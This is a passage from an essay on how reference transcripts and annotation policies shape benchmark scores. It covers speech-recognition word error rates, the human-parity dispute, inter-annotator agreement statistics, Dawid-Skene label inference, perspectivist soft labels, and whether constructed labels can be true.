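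The calculation does not follow the formula, because it uses the most favourable convention for the whole group rather than for each utterance. Suppose two utterances each score 30% against the clean reference. The first scores 10% against the verbatim reference and 20% against the legal one, and the second scores 25% and 5%. The formula uses 10% and 5%, which average 7.5%, so the EID is 22.5 points. The calculation averages each convention first, getting 17.5% for verbatim and 12.5% for legal, and uses the lower, so the EID is 17.5 points.

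This shortcut can never make an EID larger, and it usually makes it smaller. It also explains why both non-verbatim modes have an EID of exactly zero for every group when the non-verbatim reference is enforced. Under the formula, that would happen only if the clean transcript were the most favourable one for every utterance. But the formula also has a weakness, because it counts a typing mistake in the clean transcript as part of the injustice when the other two transcripts are right.

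When the same convention is most favourable for both groups, the difference between their EIDs, as Choi and colleagues calculate it, equals the change in the gap between the groups (21.68 − 13.50 = 8.18). The difference therefore adds no new information, but it can be used to check the results. For version 3 in legal mode, Choi and colleagues report a difference of −1.37 points, the only case in which controls bear the greater burden, and they discuss possible reasons at some length. However, their published gaps for that mode are 15.26 and 14.45 points, which give a difference of +0.81. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the reversal may not exist.

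Switching every benchmark to verbatim transcripts would not remove the burden on non-fluent speakers. With verbatim references enforced, the two non-verbatim modes still place an extra burden of 9.12 and 9.76 points on them. Verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts differ more for people who hesitate and restart more often, so these speakers lose more from a mismatch in either direction.

It is also unclear whether the speakers are the ones harmed. WER is a score for the recogniser, and a hospital that saw a WER of 30% instead of 17.5% might look for a better product, which could help its patients. Harm to speakers is more plausible if developers train systems to match clean references and the systems then delete hesitations that a speech therapist needs, or if a clinic rejects a system that would have recorded its patients well. The experiment measured neither effect. Choi and colleagues also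 cite research by Harrington and colleagues in which older Black adults described changing how they spoke so that a voice assistant would recognise their speech. This is a burden, but new reference transcripts alone would not remove it, because they would not change what the assistant can recognise.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts differ by about 7 to 11%, so even at the upper end they agree on roughly nine words in ten. The team calls this difference an irreducible penalty that even a perfect system can't avoid, but a system can avoid it by writing non-verbatim text when the reference is non-verbatim. The estimate also varies with which recogniser's output the team used to align the transcripts, although the distance between two texts shouldn't depend on a third.

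### Who wrote the reference

All three references in this experiment came from Rev's annotators, and five of the seven systems came from Rev. Two earlier studies, both involving Rev employees, show why this overlap could matter.

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared four human transcripts of about ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Linguists made one for the research collection that holds the interviews. Rev supplied two, and for the second the team specified the speakers' accent in the hope of getting transcribers who knew it. The company Amberscript supplied the fourth. Scoring one human transcript against another gave a word error rate of between about 10% and 20%. The two Rev transcripts, whose transcribers used the same style guide, were the most alike but still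 differed by about 10%.

Heuser and colleagues also ran Rev's recogniser and Whisper on the interviews, and found that a recogniser's WER could change by about five points depending on which human transcript was the reference. Rev's recogniser was closest to the transcripts by Rev's transcribers. The researchers think this makes sense because the recogniser was trained on transcripts by the same pool of people.

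They tested three explanations for the differences between transcripts. Verbatim choices accounted for the most differences, followed by grammar that distinguishes African American English from standard American English. Contractions and reduced forms such as "gonna" accounted for very few. Together, the three explained just under 30% of the differences, and much of the rest may be mishearing, typing mistakes or choices that nobody has classified. The 10 to 20% figure therefore doesn't measure only legitimate variety.

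The grammatical differences also show that following a convention doesn't justify every change to a speaker's words. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A transcriber who writes "she is working" may think, as Bucholtz put it, that they are doing the speaker a favour by "cleaning up" the speech, but they have changed what she said. Rev's style guide told transcribers to use "English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but they can't do both with this sentence.

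Choi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that transcription style drives disparities for speakers of African American English. The study had no comparison group of other speakers, so it did not measure a disparity.

The other study tested the effect of house style more directly. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, obtained verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts from Rev for 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls. They then merged each pair into a single reference that accepts either version wherever the two differ. They also calculated a separate WER for the passages on which both transcripts agree. The results for the earnings calls include a reversal:

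| System | Verbatim only | Non-verbatim only | Either accepted | Shared passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI, verbatim mode | 7.74 | 14.57 | 6.35 | 5.86 |
| Rev AI, non-verbatim mode | 14.06 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 4.62 |
| OpenAI | 13.11 | 6.41 | 4.50 | 3.83 |

The matching Rev AI mode has the lowest error rate against either transcript alone, but OpenAI's system has the lowest on the passages where the transcripts agree. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev AI was better at reproducing the style of the transcripts and OpenAI's system at capturing the content. OpenAI's advantage may be particular to the earnings calls, since on the podcasts its system and the two Rev AI modes had nearly equal error rates on the shared passages, between 4.29% and 4.43%.

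This weakens the finding that Whisper scores worse than Rev AI against every reference in the AphasiaBank experiment, because all three references could reflect transcription habits that Rev's recogniser has learned. House style probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Against the non-verbatim reference, Whisper's WER is about ten points higher than that of Rev AI's non-verbatim modes, while changing the human transcript in the study of African American English moved scores by only about five points. Transcripts from another company would settle how much of the difference comes from house style.

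For *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), several analysts made reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, then scored CrisperWhisper against them. An analyst who can't tell whether a speaker said "a" or "the" will probably keep CrisperWhisper's word, which is then scored as correct even though it may be wrong.

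### Cleaning up before scoring

Engineers have long known that WER counts harmless differences. They usually normalise the text before scoring, applying the same rules to the output and the reference so that, for example, "I'm" matches "I am" and "colour" matches "color". Many normalisers also delete "um" and "uh". If normalisation worked perfectly, the choice of transcription convention would matter much less.

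McNamara and colleagues tested how much transcription style affects word error rate (WER). OpenAI's system had a WER of 11.21% against verbatim podcast transcripts. Removing fillers, standardising spelling and numbers, removing stutters and repetitions, and finally removing phrases such as "you know" lowered it to 9.23%. These rules missed some differences, including repetitions of three or more words and the exact wording of overlapping speech. Accepting either the verbatim or the non-verbatim transcript lowered the WER to 5.45%.

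Accepting more answers can normally only reduce the WER, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. McNamara and colleagues concede that their method can hide human mistakes. If one transcriber mishears a name and the recogniser makes the same error, the recogniser's output counts as correct.

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, let annotators mark acceptable alternatives by hand instead. For example, the final "s" in "the player's own fantasies" may be too faint to hear, so the annotator accepts both "fantasy" and "fantasies". No general rule could do this, because the two words mean different things and listeners can usually tell which one the speaker said. For speech that nobody can make out, annotators insert a symbol that matches anything.

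They also relabelled a popular Russian test set in this way and used it to track a model as they trained it further on the matching training data. The model's progress looked different under the new labels than under ordinary normalised ones. They infer that the model was partly learning the annotators' habits and that some of its apparent improvement was not real. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, normalisation can mislead researchers about which training method works as well as how many errors remain.

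### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used a test that the US standards agency NIST had compiled in 2000. The test has two parts, Switchboard, with calls between strangers about a set topic, and CallHome, with calls between friends and relatives. The system's word error rate (WER) was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for the human transcribers.

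The human figures came from Microsoft's regular transcription supplier. Xiong and colleagues wanted to know how well professionals do in their ordinary work, so they added the recordings to a weekly batch without telling the transcribers that these were special. One person transcribed each segment and another checked it.

IBM's researchers thought Microsoft's estimate of the human error rate was too high and measured it again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three transcribers work independently and a fourth check their work. All of them first studied the conventions behind the reference transcripts, including how to write contractions and partial words. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%, which was better than Microsoft's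 transcribers on both parts but worse than IBM's best transcriber.

IBM chose its best transcriber after seeing the scores, which makes human performance look better, but this explains little of the difference. Even the worst of the three had error rates of 5.6% and 7.8% after checking. Knowing the conventions surely helped, as did the extra care. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) report in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that IBM's transcribers made roughly 12 to 18 passes through the audio in total and could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard separate segments. Hearing the whole conversation would help most with calls between relatives, who leave a lot unsaid.

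Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the Microsoft system, call human performance a "moving target" and ask how much human effort to allow, since more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would do better still. They also disclose that the Microsoft team adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to remove systematic differences from the reference, and admit this was effectively "cheating" in the humans' favour.

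In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored the same human and machine transcripts but could not reproduce the earlier figures, because nobody had described the text cleaning in detail. Under their own rules, the human transcripts had a WER of 7.0% on Switchboard and 14.0% on CallHome, and the machine transcripts had 6.9% and 12.9%. They counted a contraction as one word instead of two, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier figures.

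Mansfield and colleagues also found that people and machines make different kinds of errors. The transcribers left out 8% of conversational words, such as "um" and "uh-huh", on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome. They may not have heard some of these. But a professional who usually produces readable text may also skip an "uh-huh" out of habit, and that too counts as an error when the reference is verbatim.

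The dispute was therefore partly about facts and partly about what "human performance" should mean. A company deciding whether to replace its transcription supplier needs the Microsoft figure, while a researcher studying how much of the speech a person could recover needs something closer to IBM's. A later version of the Microsoft paper, more cautiously titled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describes such systems as "approximating" parity.

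Both teams scored their transcribers against transcripts that other people had written. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) concludes that conversational speech has no objective ground truth "outside of human transcription". Human transcripts are usually the only evidence researchers have, but that doesn't mean the speaker said nothing definite. Sedukhin and Kostin advise against using their match-anything symbol when annotators know what was said, for example because the annotator is the speaker or because someone added noise to a clear recording. In those cases, a transcriber's wrong word is an error even if it was a reasonable guess.

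### Correcting and adding references

The Switchboard references also contained mistakes. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check them against the recordings. Most of the changes reversed the effects of a script that had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. For a later IBM research system, the corrections alone reduced the WER from 4.39% to 2.72%. Most of these cases can be resolved by listening to the recording, so the corrections largely replaced false labels with true ones under much the same policy.

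Other changes were policy decisions. The team stopped penalising systems for omitting "uh-huh" and similar sounds, because Google's recogniser never outputs them and the team did not want a design choice to count against it. This fits poorly with the condition that nobody should devise a convention to help a particular system. However, the team also removed these sounds from the other systems' outputs so that those systems would not be disadvantaged. With all the changes, the IBM system's WER fell from 4.63% to 2.30%.

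IBM's system stayed ahead throughout, but the order of Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services changed three times. Amazon led under the original rules, with an error rate of 8.25% to Microsoft's 8.62%. Microsoft moved ahead when the team switched to a newer list of equivalent spellings, Amazon regained the lead with the corrected transcripts, and Microsoft finished ahead with 4.50% to Amazon's 5.01%. A buyer choosing between the two on accuracy should probably treat them as equal.

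Adding reference transcripts doesn't always change a benchmark's ranking. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) provides 5,050 recordings of spontaneous Hindi from 1,062 speakers, with three independent transcripts of each recording. The transcribers followed the same guidelines and came from the same district as the speaker. Even after the team removed punctuation and annotation marks, all three transcripts differed from one another for 75.5% of the recordings.

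The team scored ten recognisers and counted a word as wrong only if it matched none of the transcripts. The average WER fell from 24.80% with one reference to 19.66% with two and 17.76% with three, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The third transcript helped every system by a similar amount, 1.77 to 2.03 points, which would be expected if the transcripts differ mainly in spelling and other small details. None of them follows a policy that favours one type of recogniser, in the way that a clean transcript favours recognisers that omit fillers.

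Even here, the scoring method changed the order of two systems. When a system could match a different transcript at each word, Microsoft's Azure had a lower error rate than Google's Gemma 4, at 18.7% to 19.4%. Pulikodan and colleagues also scored each system against the complete set of transcripts it matched best, and Gemma 4 then came just ahead, at 26.2% to 26.6%.

Mixing transcripts word by word could in principle produce a sentence that nobody said. To check, the team asked annotators to compare 242 of the mixed references that the method had created for one system with the recordings. The annotators accepted 241 as correct transcriptions. The exception was a recording for which the system had produced no text.

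## Disagreement between annotators: error, ambiguity or different readings

Verbatim and clean transcripts differ because transcribers follow different conventions. The Hindi transcripts usually differed too, even though everyone had the same guidelines. A table of conflicting labels looks much the same in both cases.

Suppose a film website pays Ana, Ben and Carla to mark reviews "positive" or "negative". One review reads, "Two hours of rain and grief, and I loved every minute." Ana marks it positive, while Ben and Carla mark it negative.

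### Agreement beyond chance

Teams usually start by measuring how often annotators agree. In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They label the same 20 utterances as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70%.

They would agree on some of these even if they guessed. One uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so by chance both would choose it for 12% of utterances (0.3 × 0.4). Both would choose "request" for 42% (0.7 × 0.6), which makes 54% in all. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

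κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha are similar but estimate chance agreement differently. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If 95% of utterances are statements, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

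These statistics measure reliability, here meaning whether different annotators give similar labels. Artstein and Poesio warn that reliability does not guarantee validity, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, but they still treat it as a precondition for validity. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a high chance-corrected score is neither sufficient nor necessary for good labels.

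Agreement between annotators isn't sufficient to show that their labels are correct, because two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. In a more ordinary case, annotators on a project to find names in text tended to miss the same difficult names.

High agreement isn't necessary for accurate labels, because accurate annotators can get a low agreement score when one label dominates. Passonneau and Carpenter imagine two annotators who are each 90% accurate on data where 95% of items have the same true label, and they calculate a kappa of −0.05. Their calculation wrongly treats 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. If the two make mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of items and kappa is about 0.25, which is still far below 0.67, a threshold many researchers have used for acceptable agreement.

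Guidelines can also raise agreement by dictating an interpretation. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a manual that required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counts as locating her in the capital, although one clear reading is that she had left. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with each other, but this is only evidence that they followed it.

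### Inferring a hidden true label

Majority voting gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how often each observer errs when nobody knows the right answers. They applied it to patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different things.

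The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator *j* has a fixed probability θⱼ(*k*, *y*) of writing *y* when the true label is *k*, and once the true label is given, the annotators' mistakes are independent. If πₖ is the share of items whose true label is *k*, then for an item with labels *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃,

P(true label is *k*) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × θ₃(*k*, *y*₃)

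Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. For the review about rain and grief, the products are

- positive: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- negative: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability of "positive" is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, although two of the three annotators chose "negative".

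In practice the accuracies are unknown too, so the algorithm estimates them along with the labels. It can start from the majority vote, estimate each annotator's error rates against those provisional labels, use those rates to revise the labels, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Because the model estimates error rates separately for each true label, it can use labels from biased annotators. If Ben calls almost everything positive, his "positive" means little, but his rare "negative" is informative. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' judgements about the senses of 45 English words. It assigned most labels with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels. That certainty is justified only if the model's assumptions hold. If too many annotators give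 systematically wrong answers, the model can't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

Researchers now apply the method to language models that act as annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two such models and started the estimation from 400 human labels. With only two annotators, many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well, because even for a yes-or-no label there are three independent frequencies and five unknowns. The choice among these sets therefore depends on the human labels and on an assumption that annotators are usually right. *AGORA* (2026), which is about pooling the ratings of language-model judges, points out that a statistical model with a few separate classes is wrong from the outset if quality varies continuously.

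### When annotators follow different guidelines

The website told its annotators to write "positive" or "negative" but didn't say what the words referred to. Ana marks whether the reviewer liked the film. Ben and Carla mark whether the film sounds cheerful, which would help customers looking for something uplifting. Both policies are useful, but they conflict on the review about rain and grief, which Ana marks positive and the other two mark negative. The labels would be reversed for "A sunny musical that bored me to tears."

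Suppose the two policies give the same answer for 61% of reviews. Ana applies hers correctly 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla apply theirs correctly 95% of the time. If the website checks everyone against labels for whether the reviewer liked the film, Ben's and Carla's answers will match those labels only about 60% of the time. The calculation above uses these accuracies, 90% for Ana and 60% for Ben and Carla, so it gives "positive" a probability of 0.8.

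If the website checks against labels for cheerfulness instead, Ana's accuracy is about 59% and the others' is 95%. The probability of "positive" is then

(0.59 × 0.05 × 0.05) / (0.59 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.41 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.004

The same three answers to the same review make "positive" either very likely or almost impossible, depending on which policy supplied the reference labels. In the model, reliability means conformity to that policy, so we can't infer from Ben's 60% how careful he is.

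The algorithm isn't neutral, even when it runs without reference labels. Suppose all three annotators follow their own policies perfectly. Ben and Carla always agree, and Ana agrees with them on 61% of reviews. The model fits these data best with Ben and Carla at 100% accuracy and Ana at 61%. If the website replaces Carla with someone who shares Ana's policy, Ana's estimated accuracy rises to 100% and Ben's falls to 61%, though neither has changed a label.

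If Ben and Carla were each 60% accurate and made independent mistakes, they would agree on 52% of reviews. In the example with occasional slips, they agree on about 90%. So much extra agreement is a warning sign because it suggests that they share something, which could be a policy or a bad habit.

### Keeping the disagreement

Merging labels can also produce an answer that most annotators did not give. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, discusses GoEmotions, a data set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and each chose a different combination. The merging rule kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the final label was "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A model trained on the merged labels matched them better than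 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski attributes this to the model learning, at best, the rule for combining answers rather than what the commenter felt.

Researchers who call themselves perspectivists want to preserve this variation. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, rather than slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the answers can't all be right. Plank accepts that a single true label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but doubts that it does for "Is this comment toxic?" Her view is close to the middle claim, but she applies it only to some tasks.

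Aroyo and Welty go further, claiming that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and comes closest to whatever people agree on. Their experiments support a more modest claim.

Crowd workers judged which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". For each sentence, a relation's score is the number of workers who chose it, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts for all relations. If eight workers choose "treats" and six choose "prevents", the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If everyone chooses only "treats", its score is 1. All the workers chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence that said people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce.

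Aroyo and Welty use these scores to give unclear sentences less weight in training and testing. This is sensible whatever one thinks about truth, because a sentence can itself be vague. They also found that the spread of answers in their task stabilised with about 15 workers per sentence. Most data sets, however, have a single annotator for the great majority of items.

In one study, medical experts and crowd workers labelled a sentence which said that a physician had been the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. The crowd workers, who read more literally, marked no relation. The experts seem to have answered whether the relation was true, and the crowd whether the sentence stated it. Both questions have correct answers, but a developer training a program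 to extract what texts say needs the crowd's labels.

Aroyo and Welty want to protect minority readings, but they still have to remove bad annotators. They discard workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker, and report that their measures identify low-quality workers with over 90% effectiveness. This removes people who click at random, but it would also remove Ana if she were the only annotator marking whether reviewers liked the film. The method therefore protects a minority reading only if at least two annotators share it.

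Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two ways of using multiple labels. In "weak perspectivism" a team collects many labels and combines them into one, while in "strong perspectivism" it keeps them all for training or testing. Strong perspectivism is a procedure, and using it doesn't imply the strong claim about truth. A hospital could keep every radiologist's diagnosis and still believe that the patient either has a fracture or does not.

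Cabitza and colleagues think keeping each annotator's label is useful in medicine as well as for language. In a study where 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, no expert agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. Keeping the individual diagnoses would show which cases were borderline, but collecting these diagnoses is expensive, and models are harder to evaluate without a single reference. Cabitza and colleagues concede that some divergent labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and that separating these from real differences of perspective is an open problem.

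### Training and scoring with distributions

If six of ten annotators mark a review positive, a team can record "60% positive, 40% negative" instead of "positive". Researchers call this a soft label. A model can learn to predict the percentages, and a test can measure how close it comes, often with cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people chose. With *q* for the annotators' shares and *p* for the model's probabilities,

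cross-entropy = −Σ *q*(label) × ln *p*(label)

A model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.67 on this review (lower is better), and one that gives it 0.99 scores 1.85. Both models are equally correct by ordinary accuracy.

Plank's survey found that, by 2022, learning directly from unmerged labels had worked better for images than for language, though evidence for language was scarce. Researchers had also trained language models on both a single label per item and the individual annotators' labels. Most papers that introduced methods for learning from label variation still tested them against single labels. Plank urged teams to publish every annotator's labels, at least for part of the data, so that others can choose how to score.

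Soft labels still require a labelling policy. If six annotators mark whether the reviewer liked the film and four mark whether the film sounds cheerful, a label of "60% positive" depends partly on which annotators the website hired. With a different mix of annotators, the same review might be labelled 30% positive. A model could predict these percentages perfectly and still be of little use to a critic or someone looking for a cheerful film, because each needs the answer to only one of the questions.

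### Asking annotators to check their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation by asking annotators to reconsider. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators (master's students in computational linguistics and Weber-Genzel) labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They could give a pair more than one label, and they explained each label in one sentence.

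At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

In one item, the premise was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gave no maximum price, and they stood by that choice. A third chose "contradiction", citing the 5 or 6 cents in the premise, and a fourth chose "entailment". The third and fourth annotators later rejected their own explanations, leaving "neutral" as the only remaining label.

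By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing explanations that their own writers rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, though selecting labels that others accept is bound to increase agreement. Items still had an average of 1.5 labels after the self-check and 1.28 after the check by others.

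Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but a good deal remained. The self-check is fallible, because people can stand by a mistake, and they can abandon a defensible answer after reading other people's. In the preprint example, two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction" that its own writer rejected.

### One truth or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to ask whether annotators were aiming at one shared truth or at truths of their own. They adapt a model from survey research, where statisticians treat an answer as a true value plus error. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, the shared-truth version is

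Y*ᵢⱼₜ* = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is the effect of its difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ*ᵢⱼₜ* is passing noise such as tiredness. The terms combine on an underlying scale that the model converts into probabilities of particular labels. The individual-truth version replaces μⱼ with

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between how this annotator and the population understand the item. If Ben is tired and misreads a review, that belongs in σ. If he always takes "positive" to mean "cheerful", and this changes his answer for a particular review, that belongs in δ.

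Chew and colleagues modelled the second-round judgements to find out which version fits. In their model, the chance that a judge approves an explanation depends on the labeller who wrote it, the judge, the item it concerns, and the particular pairing of labeller and judge. A large variance for one of these factors means that the factor makes a large difference to approval.

They also say beforehand what results they would expect under each answer. If there is one shared truth, the item variance should be much larger than the other three. If truths are individual, the labeller and labeller–judge variances should be much larger than the item variance. The following table gives their estimates, with each variance's share of the total of all four in the last column.

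| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their results don't meet their own criterion for this. The labeller and labeller–judge variances should together exceed the item variance, but they add up to 0.25, about a quarter of it. The shared-truth pattern doesn't fit either, because the judge variance is larger than the item variance. The researchers also mention high judge variance as a sign of individual truths when discussing the criterion, but their formula rightly leaves it out. A large judge variance means that some people approve explanations more readily than others, and judges who differ in this way can still agree about which explanation is best.

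The labeller–judge variance is the most relevant to different readings, because it would be high if certain people consistently understood each other. But in four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own explanations, so some of the 0.23 may reflect how people treat their own work. All the estimates concerning people are also very uncertain because there were only four annotators.

Their other evidence is weaker than it looks. When they count a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it, differences between annotators are large (a variance of 1.41) and differences between items almost vanish. This shows that some annotators retract more of their answers than others. An annotator who never admits a mistake would have no errors on this measure, whether or not there is a shared truth.

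When Chew and colleagues count any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors vary more across items than across annotators, with variances of 0.55 and 0.09. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. However, they call an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, so ambiguity and departures from the consensus are bound to be correlated. The model's two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same label, so they can't show whether an annotator was tired on one day and alert on another, although the model appears to detect such passing noise.

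The result may also not hold for language inference in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues took all 500 examples from a collection of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Even if the labeller–judge variance had been large, it would not have proved that there were several truths. Suppose two annotators assume that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. Given "The dog chased the cat", both will say that "The cat chased the dog" follows, and each will approve the other's explanation. Their agreement would be stable and specific to the two of them, but both would be wrong. Unequal expertise can have the same effect, as when two trainee radiologists miss the same kind of fracture while two specialists see it. Chew and colleagues mention both possibilities and describe their test as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

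Their framework is still useful because it requires teams to state what pattern they expect before they merge labels. A team that finds mainly item variance should look for unclear inputs or instructions, and a team that finds large differences between annotators has reason to find out what they are doing differently.

### Variation within a policy and between policies

Some legitimate variation between annotators comes from different labelling policies. Take the premise "Tom is frying an egg" and the hypothesis "Tom is in a kitchen." If "entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true, the label is "neutral", since Tom may be camping. If it means that an ordinary reader would assume it is true, "entailment" is reasonable. This variation disappears once the instructions specify which definition to use.

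Some variation remains even when annotators share a policy. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Common sense settles that case, but it doesn't settle "I saw the man with the telescope", so two annotators could follow the same instructions carefully and still disagree about who had the telescope. Similarly, people who agree that "entailment" means what an ordinary reader would assume may disagree about how likely Tom is to be in a kitchen.

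Only variation between policies directly supports the middle claim that more than one framework can be legitimate. Annotators who follow the same policy may disagree because the input is vague, because the policy leaves room for judgement, or because there is a correct answer they can't work out. For example, doctors who disagree about a blurred scan may all be trying to answer the same question about the tumour.

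Statistics on finished labels can't reliably separate these cases, but a team could separate them by having annotators swap guidelines. If Ben starts marking whether reviewers liked the film and his labels then match Ana's, they disagreed because they were following different guidelines. If he still differs from her, the team can ask both for their reasons. He may have missed a line of the review, in which case he will probably correct his label, or the review may support both readings.

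The simplest remedy for the film website is to ask two questions, "Did the reviewer like the film?" and "Does the film sound cheerful?" Ana, Ben and Carla could then agree about the review that began their dispute. They might still disagree about whether the writer of "Well, it was certainly a film" liked it. A soft label would be more informative than a majority vote for that review.

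## Whether a constructed label can be true

Annotators can agree on the answer to a clear question and still be wrong. People in central and eastern Europe used to eat the brown roll-rim, a common woodland mushroom, and thought it was safe once cooked. In some people it triggers an immune reaction that destroys red blood cells, and in 1944 it killed the German mycologist Julius Schäffer. If someone had turned a field guide of the time into a data set, the label for this species might well have been "edible", which would have been false even though it matched expert opinion.

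A realist about labels holds that a mushroom's label is true or false because of the mushroom itself, and that experts' opinions are only evidence. The strong version of the claim that ground truth is constructed contradicts this view.

### Choosing a description and making a fact

The philosopher Paul Boghossian defends realism in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He grants that people choose how to describe the world, and that their choices depend on their needs and interests. But he holds that some facts about the world exist before people adopt a way of describing it. In his view, Richard Rorty and other constructivists deny this with arguments that show only that people choose their descriptions.

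Högberg and colleagues make a similar leap. They consider the objection that ground truths are simply the best representations of natural facts, and reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. The reasoning seems to be:

1. The makers of a data set could have chosen other instruments, categories or experts.
2. With those choices, the data set would have contained different labels.
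3. Therefore its labels are not objective truths.

The premises are true of almost any data set, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A surveyor who measures the length of a bridge could have measured its width instead and written down a different number, but the length may still be exactly right. To reach their conclusion, Högberg and colleagues would have to show that other choices lead to labels that contradict the existing ones and are just as correct.

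They also point out that radiologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. This is a good reason not to treat experts as infallible. But if a radiologist reads the same scan twice, calling a lesion malignant in March and benign in June, and means the same thing by "malignant" both times, one of her readings is wrong. Hospitals worry about such variation because wrong readings harm patients.

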